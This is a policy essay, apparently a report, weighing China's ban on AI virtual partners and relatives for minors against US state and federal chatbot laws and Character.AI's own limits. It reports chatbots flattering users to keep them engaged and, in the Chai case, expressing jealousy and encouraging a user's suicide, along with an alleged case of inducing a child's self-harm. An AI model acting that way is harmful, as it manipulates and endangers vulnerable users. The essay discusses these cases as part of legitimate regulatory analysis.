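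4. The authorities can apply the ban at an acceptable cost.

Anyone who rejects one of these premises has a reason to reject the ban. The first two would justify some regulation, but time limits or parental controls might be enough. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, which implies that those measures would not be enough.

### The reasons given in China

A CAC official said the companion rules aim to promote the industry's sound development and protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights, according to Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). None of these aims explains why a virtual brother should be illegal when a virtual friend is not, but scholars have given fuller reasons.

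Xin Yanyan (辛艳艳), a researcher at Fudan University, told Legal Affairs Reference that AI offers "pseudo-intimacy" because it agrees with its users and flatters them, without the conflict that comes with human relationships. Someone who confides in it for long enough may stop examining their own behaviour and end up in what she calls "emotional solipsism", a closed loop in which nobody contradicts them. Xin accepts that AI companionship can comfort people, as long as they keep their ties to others.

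The Xiamen University scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (董慧娟, 汪彬) treat flattery as a design choice, because a companion that agrees with its users keeps them longer and earns the company more. They want safety to take priority over the industry's growth when the two can't be reconciled. They also cite Chinese press reports that AI chat software had induced a 10-year-old girl to cut her wrist, but they don't mention whether the character played a partner, a relative or a friend.

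### Attachment and the character's role

Loneliness may explain attachment better than age does. Xin cites research on Replika in which users tended to become attached after a bad experience or when they lacked company. If loneliness is the main cause, the first premise holds for lonely minors and adults, but not for a sociable 16-year-old who plays with an AI boyfriend much as she would read a romance novel. The ban would cover her too.

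Defenders can reply that a provider can't tell which minors are lonely, so a rule has to protect all of them. They can add that minors have less impulse control than adults. According to Xin and colleagues, the plaintiff in the Setzer lawsuit argued in the complaint that the part of the brain responsible for impulse control and judging risk keeps developing until about 25. This is one side's argument, and it would apply equally to a 22-year-old, whom the ban doesn't cover.

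The role a digital human plays could still affect how a minor responds to it. A partner invites promises of exclusivity, and a parent has authority. A child might obey a character called "dad" but ignore the same instruction from a "classmate". New York lawmakers seem to have had a similar worry, because a law they passed in 2026 bars chatbots from implying that they have "an authority figure role" with a minor. This argument is based on what the roles mean in ordinary life, and nobody has measured the difference in children. Roles probably do affect some minors this way, but it's unclear how many.

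### Damage to relationships and safety

Xin's point about friction is clearest in romance. A boy learns something when a real girlfriend gets bored, disagrees with him or wants to see her friends instead, but a virtual girlfriend need not make any demands on him.

Xin also describes a Belgian man in his thirties who killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of frequent conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. The chatbot expressed jealousy of his wife, told him that his children were dead and encouraged his suicide. The case shows how a character in a partner-like role can be hostile to a user's real family, but it can't establish a risk to minors in general, because the man was an adult and already in despair about climate change.

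The main objection to a complete ban is that minors' distress may come before their dependence on AI. The longitudinal study of Chinese adolescents found that distress predicted dependence on AI, but not the reverse. Some teenagers may also have few good relationships to lose. For example, a boy whose father beats him doesn't give up a good relationship with his father when he talks to a virtual uncle.

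A defender of the ban could answer that the state shouldn't wait for proof. If virtual partners teach teenagers to expect a partner who never disagrees, the evidence will come only after those teenagers have grown up. They could add that most teenagers would lose very little by waiting until 18. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't explain why China would ban virtual partners for minors but allow virtual best friends, who could teach the same lesson if they never disagree.

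### What American laws do instead

California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025 that left virtual partners legal for minors. California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Xin, it requires an app to tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to AI, and to suggest a break at least every three hours. The app must also take reasonable measures to avoid showing these users sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in explicit conduct.

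The operator must have a procedure for responding when a user of any age talks about suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. It must publish the procedure and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher.

New York's first law, in force since 5 November 2025, is simpler. An app must have a crisis procedure and tell every user that they aren't communicating with a human, both at the start and at least every three hours after that. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $15,000 a day, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund. Xin and colleagues point out that this law has no separate provisions for minors.

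Both states went further in 2026. On 10 September California enacted SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that it imposes time limits on minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that California now also requires yearly child safety assessments and independent audits. Legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 243 a year earlier after the technology industry objected. SB 1119 also makes companies liable if they fail to prevent romantic role-play with minors.

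New York's second law is stricter. The governor signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature that operators may not offer to minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has human emotions, imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, flatter the user, ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings, or encourage secrecy. It also may not use personal matters that the user mentioned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

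That last item covers far more than China's ban. An AI friend would violate it, and "Teacher Lin", the maths tutor, might too. The law applies to almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, with exceptions for tools such as customer service bots that can't talk about anything else. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000, nearly as much as the maximum fine under China's companion rules.

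New York also requires operators to use an approved method to establish that a user isn't a minor before offering the listed features. Operators can accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. A teenager in New York therefore shouldn't be able to reach a virtual partner by pressing "I understand", as reporters could on several Chinese apps.

The GUARD Act, a US federal bill from Senator Josh Hawley, would ban AI companions for minors. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) describes AI companions as chatbots designed to show empathy, ask personal questions and provide emotional support, so the bill would ban virtual friends as well as partners. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to Hawley’s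 office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

The committee vote on 30 April was unanimous, but the full Senate had not voted on the bill by the end of June and seems not to have done so by early December. The House passed its own package of child safety bills in June. A Senate committee later advanced four competing proposals, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

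Character.AI restricted minors before any of these laws required it to. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day and gradually lowered the limit. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with its characters. The company faced several lawsuits at the time, so this was hardly a free choice. A company can also reverse a voluntary limit at any time.

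| Measure | Virtual partner for a 15-year-old | Virtual friend for a 15-year-old | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's companion rules | Banned | Allowed in minors' mode | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| New York's 2025 law | Allowed, with reminders | Allowed, with reminders | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Allowed, with reminders and limits on sexual content | Allowed, with reminders | In force since 1 January 2026 |
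| California's SB 1119 | Company liable if it fails to prevent romantic role-play | Allowed, with time limits | Signed on 10 September 2026 |
| New York's 2026 law | Banned | Banned | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| GUARD Act | Banned | Banned | Not passed |
| Character.AI's own limit | No open-ended chat | No open-ended chat | Introduced in November 2025 |

### Whether safeguards could be enough

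The laws of 2025 are a weak alternative to a ban. They rely heavily on telling users that a companion is a machine, which most teenagers already know. Xin and colleagues object that such notices assume users weigh the information rationally before deciding. A companion that remembers everything and always agrees can wear down a user's judgement over months. Instead of a ban, they propose designs that recognise a risky relationship as it develops, add "protective friction" and allow mistakes to be corrected.

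China already has stronger safeguards than these two laws provide. Its companion rules forbid emotional manipulation, the inducement of dependence, and pleas that stop a user from leaving. To defend the third premise, supporters of a complete ban therefore have to show that an AI girlfriend that complied with those rules would still be too dangerous for a 16-year-old.

The best argument for a complete ban is that it is easier to enforce. An inspector needs internal data to prove that an app induces dependence, but can check for virtual partners in a few minutes by opening a minor's account and asking a character to be his girlfriend. Chinese newspapers have done this. A company's staff can also understand "no virtual partners" more easily than "no excessive flattery", even though it is not always clear what counts as a virtual partner.

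The ban does little to protect a child who uses a parent's account, because only the rules for users of all ages still apply. Enforcing users' right to leave a conversation would help these children more.

The third premise is convincing when applied to the American laws of 2025, but it remains a guess for China's safeguards, which took effect on the same day as the ban, so nobody has seen how they work without it.

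### Xin's contrast between China and the United States

Xin sees different ideas of the user behind the American and Chinese rules. She describes the American approach as a procedural defence based on individual rational choice. Users decide how close to get to an AI and bear the consequences, and the law intervenes mainly over suicide and self-harm. In her account, the Chinese approach treats the user as a vulnerable person who belongs to a family and a society, and the state protects those relationships before anything extreme happens.

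If a 15-year-old's messages become steadily more desperate, SB 243 requires a response only once he mentions suicide or self-harm, whereas the companion rules require one as soon as he shows extreme distress. The ban similarly protects a minor's real relationships even when there is no emergency.

Xin compared the Chinese draft of December 2025 with the two state laws of that year, but American law has since changed. California now requires chatbot operators to alert parents. New York will forbid chatbots to imply a personal relationship with a minor even when the minor is in no danger, so the rule is hard to describe as a procedural defence. IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* reports that Blake Moore, who leads the GUARD Act in the House, expects it to steer minors towards more in-person interaction, a reason Chinese officials could also have given for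 their proposed ban.

Even in 2025, the American laws reflected political and legal constraints as well as a philosophy. The first version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals, the way slot machines reward players. Xin reports that legislators dropped this requirement after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that there wasn't enough evidence of addiction to justify government intervention. She adds that American courts have treated computer code and platforms' editorial choices as protected speech. Her contrast between the two countries holds up better for adults, because China's companion rules protect them from emotional manipulation while the American laws mostly let them decide for themselves.

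### Age as the only measure of vulnerability

Dong and Wang criticise the companion rules for sorting users into minors, adults and old people without a category for mental state. Under China's Civil Code, a person's capacity to make legal decisions depends on both age and mental condition. They also cite the EU's AI Act, which covers vulnerabilities due to disability or a person's social or economic situation, and Vietnam's AI law, which includes people without legal capacity.

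One alternative to a complete ban would borrow a method from finance, where a bank has to check that a risky investment suits the customer. Before a user opened a feature such as a customised romantic partner, the provider would use questionnaires and the user's behaviour to assess their age, understanding and risk level. High-risk users without anyone to look after them might lose access to the most immersive functions. Moderate-risk users would get time limits or stronger warnings, and everyone else would get the ordinary protections. The provider would repeat the assessment if a user's behaviour changed sharply, and a human would review complaints.

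Having a company judge its customers' mental health creates a privacy problem. Dong and Wang would forbid companies from using the results for any commercial purpose or treating them as a medical diagnosis. Users could also give false answers to get the partner they wanted, as some minors already lie about their age.

The scholars' proposal would add protection for vulnerable adults without asking the CAC to lift the ban for minors. Their reasoning still gives grounds to question the ban. If a provider could measure how risky a companion was for a particular user, it would be hard to justify refusing one to every 17-year-old regardless of the result. Without such a measurement, age would be a crude substitute, but a regulator could at least check it.

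### Teenagers who have no one else

The most serious objection to the fourth premise, that the ban's drawbacks are acceptable, is that some teenagers would lose support. ITIF, a Washington think tank that technology companies partly fund, argues that companions can help minors as therapists, tutors or coaches. That argument is stronger against the GUARD Act than against China's ban, which allows all three roles.

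A virtual friend could listen to most lonely teenagers in China as patiently as a virtual boyfriend could, but it isn't always a full substitute. For a gay teenager in a small town who has told nobody, a virtual boyfriend might be the only romance that feels safe, and a virtual friend that changes the subject could feel like another rejection. An orphan might want a virtual grandmother rather than a virtual classmate. Nobody knows how many such teenagers there are, but the proposed ban makes no exception for them.

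Some of this harm comes from how a ban begins. Character.AI reduced teenagers' chats over about four weeks, whereas some Chinese users found that their characters had stopped replying. The companion rules don't require a gradual ending, though a few weeks of shorter conversations and the address of a counselling service would have cost companies little. A gradual ending wouldn't help a teenager who had not yet found a companion, but it would address the clearest harm that the ban can cause.

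### Moving to less regulated apps

A ban can also backfire if teenagers move to less safe alternatives. Xin cites an industry count of 337 active, revenue-earning companion apps worldwide in July 2025, though many foreign apps are hard to reach from China. A teenager could also run a downloaded model at home, with no procedure for handling a crisis or contacting a guardian. Some teenagers already pose as adults on Chinese apps and so lose the time limits and parental controls of minors' mode.

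If a ban pushes some teenagers to riskier services, its effect on total harm depends on which teenagers move. Suppose 1,000 teenagers have virtual partners, and a ban leads 700 to give them up and 300 to move to riskier services. If all 1,000 faced the same risk before the ban, it would reduce total harm unless moving more than tripled the risk for those 300. But the teenagers who move are probably the most attached. If they accounted for 60% of the harm before the ban, it would increase total harm once their risk rose by more than two thirds.

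These figures are invented, and no one has counted how many Chinese minors moved after July. Displacement is therefore a good reason to measure the ban's effects, but not yet to reject the ban.

### One age limit for an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old

Few people would defend letting an 8-year-old have an AI girlfriend. A 17-year-old is a harder case, because the ban would deny him a simulated girlfriend even though he can legally have a human one, in some families with his parents' approval.

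Supporters of a complete ban usually distinguish virtual relationships from human ones because companies sell them. A company can test which messages bring a teenager back, and the law often treats sellers more strictly than private life. Chinese shops, for example, may not sell cigarettes or alcohol to a 17-year-old. This justifies strict rules for companies, but it doesn't show that the rules must be the same for a 17-year-old and an 8-year-old.

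The CAC could have set a second age threshold for virtual partners. Its September proposal for the State Council makes minors' mode compulsory for many services only up to 16, but keeps the ban on virtual partners until 18. A graded rule might let a 17-year-old have a virtual partner that never messages first, contains no sexual content and stops after half an hour. He would then have used such a product under supervision before getting unrestricted access at 18.

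A separate age limit for older minors would make age checks harder and give companies a reason to design romances for that group that also attract younger children. These are real administrative problems, but they don't show that a supervised virtual partner would harm a 17-year-old. On this point, the ban is probably stricter than the reasons given for it justify.

### Parents who cannot consent

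The companion rules give parents no say over virtual partners or relatives. ITIF objects that the GUARD Act would also give parents no say. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), by ITIF analyst Ambrose, argues for better parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead of blanket bans. In the Senate, the SAFE KIDS Act would base a federal framework partly on "parental empowerment", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

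Parents know things that no age check can reveal, such as whether their daughter has friends or has just lost her grandmother. But a parent who agrees to a virtual boyfriend can't know what it will say months later, and many parents take little interest in the controls they already have. Lecher reports that when Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's child safety laws, he said that "parents can't compete" with the engineering and algorithms. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a bill that would require parental safeguards but still prohibit romantic interactions with children.

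The argument for allowing parental consent is stronger for virtual relatives. Suppose a mother works in a distant city and wants her 7-year-old son to hear a bedtime story in her voice, from a character that answers his questions as she would. She knows her son and can read the conversations the next day. The ban would most likely forbid this because the character acts as his mother.

There is a case for forbidding it even here, because the character never tires and might gradually replace the phone calls that the boy needs more. But his mother can judge that risk better than the CAC can, and an exception for living relatives who agree to be copied and who supervise the copy would be narrow enough to check.
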